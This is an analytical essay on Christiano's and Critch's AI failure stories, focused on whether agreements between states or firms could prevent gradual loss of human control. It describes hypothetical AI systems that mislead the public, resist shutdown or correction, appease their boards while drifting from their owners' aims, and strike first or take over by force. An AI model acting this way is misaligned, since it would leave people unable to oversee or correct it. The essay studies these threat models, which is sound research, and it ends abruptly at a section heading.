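Only the second row concerns competition between states. Christiano writes that some states may slow down, but that they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He doesn't argue for this or estimate how rapidly it would happen, and most of the evidence on that question dates from 2023 and later.

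The sentence also covers only states that slow down while others carry on, like a firm that keeps oversight while its rival delegates. If all the leading states slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but Christiano does not discuss this possibility.

The claim that a state that slows down would fall behind economically is also in tension with the rest of Part I. Christiano notes in the same sentence that appearing prosperous is one of the goals the machines pursue, and earlier he distinguishes wealth on paper from real control over resources. If the economic figures of the states that keep racing are partly an illusion, a state that slows down loses less than it seems to. Its voters might still believe the figures and demand that it catch up. Falling behind militarily would be harder to dismiss as an illusion, but Christiano does not explain how it would happen.

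In July 2020 Ben Pace published a summary of the post and its discussion. He explained in a comment under the original that he had cut the post to half its length. His version leaves out the states that slow down, and instead says that nobody turns back because giving up AI would be like a more extreme version of Amish life, which most people do not even consider. On this explanation, people keep the technology because they like what it gives them, and they would do so even under a single world government.

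### What better bargaining could prevent

Suppose that states could reach, monitor and enforce any agreement that they all preferred to racing. Whether Part II could still happen would then depend on how much they would have to give up to reduce the danger and how large they believed the danger was.

Suppose two states each believe there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which they would lose 100, so each has an expected loss of 10. The risk disappears if both states reduce their dependence on AI, and halves if only one does. For simplicity, this example leaves out any competitive penalty. A state that acts alone then lowers its expected loss by 5, and if both act, each lowers its expected loss by 10.

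- If reducing dependence costs each state 3, each will do it whatever the other does.
- If it costs 7, neither will act alone, but both gain from acting together. Here an agreement makes the difference.
- If it costs 12, no agreement looks worthwhile to either of them.

Now suppose the true risk is 30%. Acting alone would save a state 15, so it should act even at a cost of 12, whatever others do. It fails to act because it has misjudged the risk, which better bargaining cannot correct. Christiano stresses that the risk is hard to estimate and may be expensive to reduce, so this last case is a natural reading of Part II. But he does not rule out the middle case, in which better bargaining would prevent the disaster. He drew a similar distinction between bargaining and the problem people bargain over in his April 2021 reply to Critch.

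Part I is harder to prevent by agreement, because the parties cannot say what is going wrong. But the story includes an early period in which people's corrections still work. The parties could adopt a blunt rule at that stage, such as reserving certain decisions for people, without foreseeing how the measures will fail later. States that bargained well could therefore avoid Part I, but they would have to act early, while incomes were rising and the figures looked good.

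Christiano's own research aimed to make such agreements less necessary. In an August 2019 interview for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said a key requirement was that aligned systems be able to compete with unaligned ones. If they could, even states that greatly underestimated the danger would reduce it.

### Objections about who could still intervene

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in a comment on Christiano's post that its wording hid how the story ends, with machines controlling all the military force that matters and people unable to fight back even if they were united. Christiano replied that failure would come sooner than that, because humanity is easier to defeat in other ways than in a clean war. He was wary of stressing the final war because doing so "makes unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". This is the closest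 he comes in the discussion to a general view of coordination. He treats unity as a way to gain time, during which people would still have to solve alignment, and he does not call it unattainable.

Shulman also doubted that the world could stay for long in the condition Part I describes. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and that together they would largely reverse harms such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would lose almost all control over the future. Rohin Shah similarly expected people to use AI to strengthen their own reasoning, and thought the problem in Part I would probably be solved by default.

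These objections challenge the claim that most of Part I depends on, that human understanding falls behind permanently. The objections assume that people can tell good advice from bad. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied to Shulman that a partly aligned system asked to solve alignment might aim at the wrong thing, so people would need solutions they could check themselves.

Christiano accepted that the condition might not last long. He expected dangerous AI to arrive shortly before an extremely rapid acceleration in technology, and he guessed that machines might take over by force about a year after things went badly wrong. If he is right, governments that wait until the trouble is visible will only have time to carry out an agreement they prepared earlier.

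Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, gave a reason why restrained states would fall behind, which the post lacks. Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow, but AI systems could avoid much of that difficulty by merging their goals. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, for reasons of safety or ideology. Others, seeking an advantage, would allow it, until a single AI controlled a whole economy and turned on humanity. Here too, the countries act separately. A treaty against such mergers would be difficult to monitor, because AI systems at separate companies could share goals without the companies formally merging.

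Christiano answered that this would make the risks he described worse without changing their basic form. He wanted a story about business as usual, so that readers could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about conditions that would make it worse, such as war and "people being asleep at the wheel". By his account, then, the story does not need unusually negligent governments.

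Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, asked whether the most influential AI systems might police the rest, since they would have the most to lose from a collapse. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could wreck the existing order by all launching coups at once but are unlikely to do so without a way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that influence-seeking systems might strike first because they expected people to coordinate and take their influence back. If so, people who began to organise too late could set off the disaster they were trying to prevent. Dai added that the systems would not need a close alliance, since many commanders in China's warlord era seized power in the same period without one.

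Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. Coordinating a catastrophe would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. He later lowered his confidence in the scenario after rereading the post. He wrote that it did not specify which shocks people could recover from, or how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with the systems one at a time. This vagueness is also a problem for anyone drafting a treaty, who would need at least a rough idea of how much automation is too much.

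### How Part I could become permanent

Sam Clarke worked on the post during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Clarke wanted to know why people could not correct the failure described in Part I once they saw it happening, and described five mechanisms that could prevent them.

*Short-term incentives* discourage people from acting alone. A police chief who stops using a biased prediction program may see reported crime rise and lose a promotion, even if every chief would prefer that nobody used it.

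*Regulatory capture* follows when powerful people profit from the systems. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, as regulators considered new rules.

*Genuine ambiguity* helps defenders of the new systems, because they have good statistics while critics may have only a sense that life could be better. Clarke adds that parties who disagree about how serious a problem is will find it harder to act on it together.

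*Dependency and deskilling* make it harder to stop using AI. Clarke doubts that anyone would give up electricity even if researchers found that it would harm humanity in the long run. Giving up AI could be even harder, because society might have closed most of the schools that train human doctors and lawyers.

*Opposition* comes from the AI systems, which would score worse if people switched them off or changed their objectives. The systems might mislead the public, divide reformers or cut funding for research into better ones.

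Clarke thus supplies the collective action problem that Christiano only touches on. But Clarke expects incentives, lobbying and ambiguity mainly to delay a response, and relies on dependency and opposition to make the loss permanent. In a comment under Clarke's post, Shah agreed that those two matter most. Christiano later took a similar view. In a remark that a commenter called Mau quoted under the original post, he said that AI systems' pursuit of power is the main way the problem becomes locked in. Ngo (2021), in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, read Part I as a story about limited systems without plans of their own, but Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw any such distinction. If the systems can plan and resist, even a perfect agreement among people might fail once it came into force.

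Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Māori tribes sold land in exchange for guns and metal tools, and those without guns suffered in the Musket Wars. Christiano gives no concrete case like this, in which a group quickly suffered heavy losses for holding back. The danger was also unclear at first. Trade made the Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The tribes could have escaped the pressure to trade land for guns only by refusing together, and Clarke does not examine whether they tried.

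In the case of climate change, the first three mechanisms delayed action despite the Kyoto Protocol. Farming is an example of dependency. It arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, but they could not go back to hunting and gathering, which could no longer feed the larger population. Clarke picked these cases because the mechanisms operated in them, calls them far from decisive, and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms did not lead to lock-in. The Montreal Protocol is a good candidate, and Clarke's account helps explain its success, because people could stop using CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

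### Christiano's forecast was more hopeful than his stories

In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the number made up. It is an average over good and bad outcomes, not a 10% chance of extinction. He was optimistic partly because of what he called "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. One was a reasonable chance that people who could not solve the alignment problem would not build AI that destroyed everything they valued.

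He thinks that chance depends on how well someone can explain the danger. People do not want to build AI that turns against them, and many could act if a researcher showed that muddling through by trial and error was bound to fail. They would do less if they only suspected it might fail. Christiano expected the case to become clearer over time if the danger was real, but in Part I people find the danger harder to see as it grows. The interview gives his forecast across all outcomes, while the post describes those in which the saving throws have failed. His more detailed story of April 2021 returns to how institutions might respond.

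He also warned that the saving throws are not independent, because a society too incompetent to solve alignment is also more likely to fail at coordination. Both stories begin with alignment unsolved, so readers should expect their institutions to be weaker than those in the world at large. This gives Christiano some reason to leave out a successful agreement, although he never says how much weaker the institutions would be.

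## March 2021: Critch's stories assume that no bargain is struck

Christiano wrote a single sentence about competition between states. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who researches AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, made competition the main cause of the disaster. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains four versions of the Production Web, a story about automated companies, and two versions of a story about a sudden war. Critch changes which people and machines do what in each version, but humanity dies out in all of them.

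### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who pay more attention to the route, can swap places with those following them and the group will still arrive.

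The example offers some hope. If someone wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant, persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading that member to leave the others. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole.

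The walkers are in something like the two firms' assurance game. Each wants to be where the others are, so once the group has changed its mind, nobody gains much by going to the first restaurant alone. Firms are in that position only if they recognise a large enough shared loss. Otherwise, persuading the whole industry achieves little, because each firm has a reason to break its word afterwards. The example leaves out enforcement, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought was the hardest part for states.

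Critch suspects that a robust process usually has a control loop, meaning feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure. When one firm holds back, faster producers take its customers and grow while it shrinks. He remarks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe say little about such loops in their writing on structural risk.

Some loops protect people. Critch recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, whose routines keep dangerous work safe, and he endorses Clark and Hadfield's 2019 proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks. A treaty could also be a protective loop if it kept working after the governments that signed it lost office.

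### How governments lose track of the Production Web

Version 1a begins when several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes including the chief executive. Largely automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic factories, until as a group they can supply everything they need. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers.

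Governments struggle to regulate these companies. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Courts don't stop them either, because antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by whether it harms consumers, and consumers are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that the machines are not serving people, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out.

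A legislature could remove either obstacle. Any government funded by taxes has a strong reason to object when its largest companies start trading in money it cannot trace, and a parliament can replace a legal standard that does not cover the harm. Critch does not explain why no legislature acts. Version 1b changes only the order of events, with software replacing engineers before it replaces managers, and governments fail in the same way.

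In version 1c the banks automate too and keep up with the companies. Governments demand regular reports on the companies' spending, how it serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. This time the obstacle is competition between countries. Some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or "fall behind in significance". Later, some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but officials find that this would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

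This is the closest any of the stories comes to an argument about agreement between states. It resembles Christiano's sentence about states that brake, but Critch shows how the pressure works when companies move and take exports and incomes with them. As in Christiano's post, each country decides alone. Nobody in Critch's story proposes a common standard that would leave the companies with no lenient country to move to. Critch also cites evidence against treating the outcome as inevitable. He notes that Hunt (2020) found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom, and that competition is likely to differ between industries.

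### A version in which the machines do the bargaining

Version 1d takes little more than a year. On its first day a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free software that negotiates business deals. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are automated businesses that make deals and earn a share of the profits. Five DAOs exist on day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some DAOs run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to make deals.

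Before people can organise any opposition, the DAOs are building well-defended industrial sites. One of them builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000. Homeowners whose property loses value receive cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. Some officials worry, but Critch writes that because the DAOs appear beneficial, governments act more slowly and with less coordination than they would against an obvious threat such as a pandemic.

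Monitoring and enforcement cannot solve the officials' problem here, because most of the people they answer to believe that there is no shared loss, or even that there is a shared gain. Part I of Christiano's post has the same obstacle, over a much longer period. Critch's version is less plausible in one respect, since a company that gave away 100,000 houses a day would attract enormous attention, and governments have often restricted foreign or monopolistic firms that sold cheap and popular goods. His DAOs offset this by choosing much of the news that people read.

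Several bargains succeed in version 1d, all arranged by DAOs. One DAO brokers a deal in which every nuclear-armed country gives up its nuclear weapons, after armed drones have visited some of the leaders. Three others, covering the planet with factories, avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Critch evidently thinks that rivals can sometimes agree. But the people in his story never propose a bargain, even though the machines reach theirs within months and over stakes as high as any that people face.

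### Flash War

In the Flash War stories, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's arsenal, and each promises to destroy the other if it sees an attack. The systems retaliate automatically in one version, while in the other, officials read the systems' reports and have public instructions to retaliate. In both versions, Country A's system malfunctions and everyone dies.

In one version, people remain in charge of the final decision, but their orders leave them nothing to decide. An agreement to keep people in control of weapons would not alone have prevented that war. The countries would also have needed different orders, or a way to question an alarm before acting on it. Critch accepts that better detectors would make such a war less likely, but he considers the policy of answering threats with threats an essential part of the cause. He describes the background condition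 as a high level of distrust with no solution for de-escalation.

In Flash War, each country can observe the other's arsenal with AI, so it is odd that they have no agreement. Arms control usually lacks this kind of monitoring, but the superpowers could limit missile defences in 1972 because satellites let each check on the other. One possible explanation, based on Coe and Vaynman's argument, is that the AI systems may reveal where weapons are as well as how many there are, which would help an attacker as much as an inspector. Critch does not say whether the countries ever tried to negotiate. He says a slower war would give peacemakers more time, although two sides that each reluctantly built deadlier robots could still wipe out humanity.

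### The step that never varies

Officials attempt some restraint in every Production Web story, but in each, as in Flash War, nobody tries a measure that might have helped.

| Story | Attempt at restraint | Measure that nobody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Production Web 1a and 1b | Regulators try to follow the companies' trades | A ban on payments that officials cannot trace |
| Production Web 1c | Governments demand reports, and citizens ask for a shutdown | A common standard for all the leading economies |
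| Production Web 1d | Some officials worry, and governments respond slowly | A halt to new factories while officials investigate |
| Flash War | None | A joint procedure for checking alarms |

Critch uses the different versions to show that the outcome does not depend on who carries out each step. For the web to escape human control, he writes, it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". But every version assumes that they do. The comparison shows that the order of automation may not matter much, and that it may not matter whether old banks automate or new ones replace them. It does not show that the process would also withstand agreements, because Critch did not write a version in which the leading governments adopt a common rule and the web escapes anyway.

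### Every board wishes the others would stop

Christiano and Carl Shulman objected that such disasters could hardly happen if each machine really served its owner. Critch replied by describing how he imagines a company's board working with its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects the machine's course. Then the board decides that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the machine to act without consulting it. The machine may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to strike a bargain.

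Critch agreed that this is a bargaining failure. He had thought this would be obvious to readers, but said it would have been clearer to write "bargaining failure" or "bargaining non-starter" at more points in the stories. He explained that each board in the stories approves of its own small loss of control and wishes everybody else would stop.

Small losses matter to Critch because he treats alignment as a matter of degree. He points out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. A very nearly aligned machine could therefore end up far from what its owners wanted if it makes a very large number of decisions and nobody corrects it.

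The boards' wish would fit either two-firm game, but Critch compares the story to a prisoner's dilemma and calls the companies' pursuit of profit a tragedy of the commons. On that reading, a board would drop its own meetings even if the others kept theirs, so the boards would need someone to enforce a bargain. If they recognised a large enough shared loss, they would be in the assurance game instead, and a credible joint announcement might be enough.

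Critch leaves open whether the boards ever talk. He attributes their concessions to "failed or non-existent bargaining" and points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and has since become a practical question for AI companies. Antitrust law would explain why the boards cannot settle the matter privately, but it would not stop a legislature from ordering all of them to hold the meetings. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the RAAP concept, commented as tkgilbert that the most likely route to multipolar failure is a market failure that may require new grounds for enforcing antitrust law against AI firms. The two remarks are compatible, since antitrust law can be used both to break up a dangerous concentration of companies and to forbid a useful pact among them. But a government that wanted to step up enforcement and still allow such a pact would have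 to write its exemptions carefully.

### The reasons Critch does give

In the comments, Critch offers some reasons why agreements to preserve human control might fail while others succeed. One is the complexity of what the parties have to write down. He expects machines to bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as maximising production, but to fail over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. This fits version 1d, where DAOs can draw a border between factories. It also fits the complaint by Askell and her colleagues that a vague agreement makes it unclear whether a party has broken it.

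The difficulty may be smaller than he suggests, because an agreement can protect something complex with a simple rule. "Every board must review its automated chief executive's decisions once a month" is no harder to state than a border. Compliance would be harder to verify, but better inspection might solve that.

Another reason no bargain is struck is that people may not notice when they need to negotiate. Critch imagines two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business forms within A. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The subculture comes to dominate A and makes it more productive, until A threatens B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. Critch says the advantages gained at each step are too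 small to alarm regulators, but are not small once they accumulate.

How much time this leaves depends on how much faster A's economy grows than B's, which Critch does not specify. If the difference is 1% a year, A's economy takes about seventy years to double in size relative to B's, and the leaders of both cultures would have to keep missing the cause for all that time. If it is 10% a year, doubling takes about seven years, but B's leaders would probably see the difference in their trade figures within two or three. Critch could answer that they would see A's success without seeing any danger in it, as people do in version 1d. The story would then depend more on people misreading the change than on the change being subtle.

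Critch's most general reason is that he believes firms deploy a technology once it is reliable enough, and he treats this as roughly the only factor. By default, he thinks, "enough" will mean enough to maintain or increase the owner's competitive advantage, rather than enough for a world economy in which humanity survives.

The difference between these standards can be large. Suppose that each use of a system earns its owner 0.05, and that each failure costs the owner 1 and everyone else 9. The owner profits as long as fewer than 5% of uses fail. Once everyone's losses are counted, the system is worth using only if fewer than 0.5% fail. Engineers who make systems more reliable help the owner reach the 5% standard sooner, but they don't change the standard. So Critch thinks such research mostly brings deployment forward without making deployed systems safer.

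This explains why competition produces a bad result when nobody intervenes, and why intervening would be valuable, but not why nobody intervenes. A law that made owners pay for all the harm would move the standard from 5% to 0.5%, and governments already do something similar with drug companies. Critch's stories must also assume that courts and legislatures cannot see the harm or cannot agree to charge for it.

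Critch thinks humanity is on track to fail at this bargaining problem unless researchers make significant new progress on bargaining, including on fairness and transparency. As a modest example of a technical invention that changes how people cooperate, he cites blockchain contracts, which carry out agreed terms automatically and in the open. He proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", but concedes that more work is needed to determine what that level is in any given industry and what would persuade its firms that a new arrangement was more cooperative. So he regards agreement as achievable with tools that do not exist yet, but he gives no survey of past agreements to support his claim that existing tools will fail.

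### Markets that always choose the most efficient option

The stories also assume that firms adopt each improvement as soon as it becomes available. Adam Shimi objects to this in a largely admiring review of the post, found in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*. He writes that Critch assumes a significant part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Shimi argues that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a company that automates. He expects that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

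The size of the problem depends on the structure of the market. The web needs a complete chain of automated suppliers, from raw materials and land to electricity and robots, but not every firm has to automate. Suppose the chain has ten links with one firm at each, and each firm independently has a 90% chance of automating fully within some period. The chance of a complete chain is then only about 35%. If each link instead has five competing firms, each with just a 50% chance, the chance of a complete chain rises to about 73%, because one automated firm per link is enough. Competition can therefore produce the web even when most firms are slow to automate, while a monopoly at any link can delay it.

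That supports Gilbert's advice to look at the structure of the market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at particular firms. It also gives governments a smaller task than regulating the entire economy. Critch's web relies on property, construction and utilities, where public authorities in most countries issue permits and licences. If those authorities kept people in charge of one indispensable link, the other companies could automate completely and still depend on human decisions. The companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for permission to replace that link, or to build in a country that allowed it, which again raises the problem of the missing agreement in version 1c.

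Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI risk researcher, disagreed with Shimi's praise on different grounds. He accepted that structural problems are real, but thought that the biggest dangers come from systems with aims of their own and that the post distracts readers from those dangers.

### A low forecast that later rose

In the April 2021 comments, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity involuntarily goes extinct. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single system or group. He considered competition the larger danger, but his estimate still allows for many futures in which people reach a bargain or never need one.

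He added that both figures had fallen significantly in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harmful outcomes and so to prepare for them, and because governments were putting pressure on technology companies. The second reason is hard to reconcile with his stories, in which regulation falls behind every time. He also welcomed the European Union's data protection law because it began a process in which governments decide what companies may design their systems to do. In his forecast, then, regulation can make a difference. He left that possibility out of the stories to describe the problem, which he says he considers tractable.

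By October 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *All of Andrew_Critch's Comments + Replies*, he gave a 35% chance of extinction through loss of control and an additional 50% through what he calls industrial dehumanisation, for a total of 85%. These categories do not exactly match those of 2021. Industrial dehumanisation, as he describes it in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), closely resembles the Production Web. Companies gradually automate a set of industries that can sustain an economy without people, and in most of these cases he expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

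His explanation had also changed. In 2021 the boards all disliked what they were doing but could not agree to stop. In the 2024 post Critch expects extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful share of people will be "okay with that". In the story of cultures A and B, members of the subculture already did not care whether humanity survived. If some parties accept extinction, no agreement exists that all of them would prefer, so the failure is no longer a bargaining failure in the sense defined earlier. Those who object have to outvote or outcompete the others.

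Critch's 2024 remedy reflects this. He wants to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, starting with healthcare, so that companies with money and influence have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive. These companies could lobby for such policies one country at a time, without waiting for rival firms or states to sign an agreement, but they too would have to survive competition from industries that don't need people.

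## April 2021: The dispute over whether competition alone could cause the disaster

Critch published his stories on 31 March 2021, and Christiano, Shulman and others disputed them in the comments during April. Christiano and Critch agreed about a good deal. Christiano wrote that the world would be better if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that the ability to coordinate is a critical factor in almost any story about extinction. That month he also posted a story of his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He said Critch's post was similar in many ways and had reminded him to share it. But Critch thought competition could destroy humanity even if each company's machines served it well enough to keep its board content, while Christiano thought this could happen only if the machines had stopped serving their owners.

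If Christiano is right, engineers might prevent the disaster by making aligned systems cheap, without any agreement between firms or states. Critch's view implies that someone would still have to negotiate an agreement, even if the engineering were good.

### Why an aligned company would let its shareholders die

In the Production Web scenario, automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them, and everyone dies, including the shareholders. Christiano asked how this could happen if the machines running each company were trying to benefit its shareholders.

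Christiano granted that competition pushes all companies, including aligned ones, to automate, trade quickly and produce as efficiently as they can. But he argued that this pressure does not determine how they spend the proceeds. People today make things mostly to get what they want, and an aligned company would likewise spend its wealth as its owners wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its machines would work as hard to secure them as the companies in the story work to secure electricity. An automated chief executive that foresaw the disaster would explain it to the board, because the outcome would be a disaster by its own standards too. The story therefore requires machines that have identified an outcome far better for their owners but do not pursue it. Christiano called that severe misalignment and concluded that better intent alignment would basically resolve the stories. Vanessa Kosoy,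 another alignment researcher, read them the same way.

Critch's text partly supports this reading. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from training on productive business practices. When Christiano said this sounded like a plain statement that the firms were misaligned, Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to call them misaligned.

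Critch argued in his defence that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, each board stops meeting its automated chief executive to keep pace with rivals, and so gives up a little alignment while wishing the other boards would not. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees but rejected the example. He considered it a central case of misalignment when a machine keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what the board really wants. He would expect the same result if companies deployed existing systems without any progress on alignment.

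The dispute was partly about words, and one commenter thought the two men's stories differed only semantically. But Christiano and Critch also disagreed about what a machine does when nobody is checking it. By Christiano's definition, an aligned machine keeps trying to do what its board wants while the board is away, and although it will make mistakes, it will correct those it notices. Critch's calculation, in which 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, holds only if errors accumulate uncorrected. He considered the possibility that a machine close enough to perfect alignment would move itself closer, but he doubted that the range of "close enough" was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering how other parties bargain. Neither man had evidence, since nobody had yet built a machine that could run a large company.

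Another commenter wondered whether Christiano and Critch were picturing different situations. If a small team can check an AI system in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition causes the harm by making even that check look wasteful. A company that stopped work for two days every quarter would lose about 2% of its time. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as systems improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still be too slow for the market.

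Someone else questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. Managers try to raise the share price, and they might do that by polluting a river that the shareholders drink from. A machine that faithfully served those managers would show the same disregard for the river. This supports Critch's case, although the shareholders could still vote, and would have a strong reason to do so if the pollution made them ill.

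### How many nearly aligned machines it takes

One commenter gave an example with two AI systems that are each "pretty much aligned". Each puts 90% of its weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. In training, they have learned to play Nash equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition, the two systems make the Earth uninhabitable.

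The example is more convincing with many systems than with two. Suppose that human values and control of resources are each measured from 0 to 1, and that every system gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A system that competes gains 0.5 in control, which is worth 0.05 to it after weighting. If every system competes, human values fall from 1 to 0, and each system contributes equally to the fall. With two systems, a competitor destroys half of all human values, a weighted loss to itself of 0.45, so it does better to hold back whatever the other does. With ten systems, the loss it causes itself is 0.09, and holding back is still better. With twenty, the loss is 0.045, which is less than the gain of 0.05, so each system does better to compete. All twenty then compete, and each loses 0.9 and gains 0.05.

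With these invented numbers, competition can ruin a world of more than eighteen nearly aligned machines if they cannot make a deal. The commenter doubted that the machines would be so bad at making deals, arguing that a system that chose its plans by predicting what people would approve of would avoid a pattern people would hate. The commenter also argued that a system that was bad at bargaining would be worse at acquiring resources, so it might never become powerful enough to do such harm.

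Others asked why the machines would not negotiate on their owners' behalf. An automated chief executive could warn its board about where the race was leading, propose a plan for restraint and take it to the other companies, many of which would be working on similar plans. Kosoy argued that people could ask aligned but uncooperative machines to design cooperative ones. The machines would also have reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others were doing so.

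Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned machine is not automatically good at bargaining. But the automated companies in the Production Web get ahead partly because they negotiate faster and more creatively than people do. Critch therefore has to explain why they would still fail to agree on restraint, and his explanation is that human values are harder to bargain over than production targets.

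### What it costs to look after people

Christiano's second argument would apply even if the competitors never reached a deal. Critch feared that companies with no plan except to acquire more resources would beat those that also cared about other things, such as people's relationships with their children. Christiano thought the purely acquisitive companies would win "very, very slowly". In his example, the average saver puts aside 99% of its income and one saver puts aside 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that one saver's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

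A simple model gives a smaller loss than Christiano's rough figure, which would strengthen his case. Suppose everyone earns the same return on wealth, and each party's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income it saves. If the economy grows by a factor of 10⁴ while most parties save 99%, the wealth of a party that saves 95% grows by a factor of 10 to the power 4 × 95/99, or about 6,900. That party keeps about 69% of its original share. At 3% a year, the economy would take about three centuries to grow that much.

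The result depends on the gap being small. Christiano mentioned a much larger gap when he listed advantages that power-seeking organisations might have. People save only about 25% of the world's income, while organisations that wanted nothing but power would save close to 100% of theirs. In the same model, a country that saved 25% would grow 10-fold while those around it grew 10,000-fold. It would be richer than before, but its share would fall about a thousandfold, leaving it almost powerless.

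But a country doesn't have to keep spending 75% of its income as that income grows. Christiano pointed out that people's safety and present quality of life would cost little compared with what such an economy produces. Suppose the 25% saver holds its spending at the original amount and saves the rest. When its rivals have grown by a factor *G*, it has grown by 0.25*G* + 0.75. At *G* = 10,000 that is about 2,500, so its share has fallen to about a quarter of what it was, and it stays there.

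None of this covers a firm that slows down because people check its machines' decisions. Such a firm may save as much as its rivals and still earn a lower return. If the checks halve its return, it grows 100-fold in the time its rivals grow 10,000-fold. The table gives all four cases, which are calculated under the simple model and are not predictions about any real economy.

| Who falls behind | Its growth while rivals grow 10,000-fold | Share it keeps |
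|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% of income; rivals save 99% | About 6,900-fold | About 69% |
| Always saves 25%; rivals save nearly 100% | 10-fold | About 0.1% |
| Saves 25% at first and never raises its spending; rivals save nearly 100% | About 2,500-fold | About 25% |
| Saves as much as its rivals but earns half their return | 100-fold | 1% |

The dispute is therefore about how large the competitive penalty is and whether it shrinks as the economy grows. Christiano's example shows that the penalty for being generous to people can be small, but it does not show the same for caution. He wrote that the penalty for preserving human values is extremely low unless intent alignment turns out to be hard. If it is hard, a firm that insists on alignment may be in the bottom row.

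Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried that companies that ignored human values might quickly outcompete the rest in the early phase. The model gives him some support. By the time its rivals have grown tenfold, a country that never raises its spending has suffered nine-tenths of its eventual loss and holds about a third of its original share. Whether it could still defend itself at that size depends on weapons and alliances, which the model leaves out.

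Christiano added that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than a gap of a few percentage points in savings rates, and he could not tell what had happened to taxes in Critch's story. A tax of 4% of income would bring the 99% savers down to 95%. Bringing the most extreme savers down to 25% would take a tax of about 75%, which would give them a much stronger reason to move to a country that did not charge it. Christiano guessed that Critch was imagining that low-tax countries would win. He expected that to happen even more slowly, and to matter much less than the property armies seize in wars.

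He thought war was one of the two most obvious ways this kind of competition would cause harm. Blocs with high and low savings rates might fight each other, or countries might race to claim resources in space where property rights were insecure. If those were the main dangers, he wrote, it would be important to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange. Critch shared the concern about war, but neither said what such a treaty would contain.

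### Why the ruthless would pull ahead

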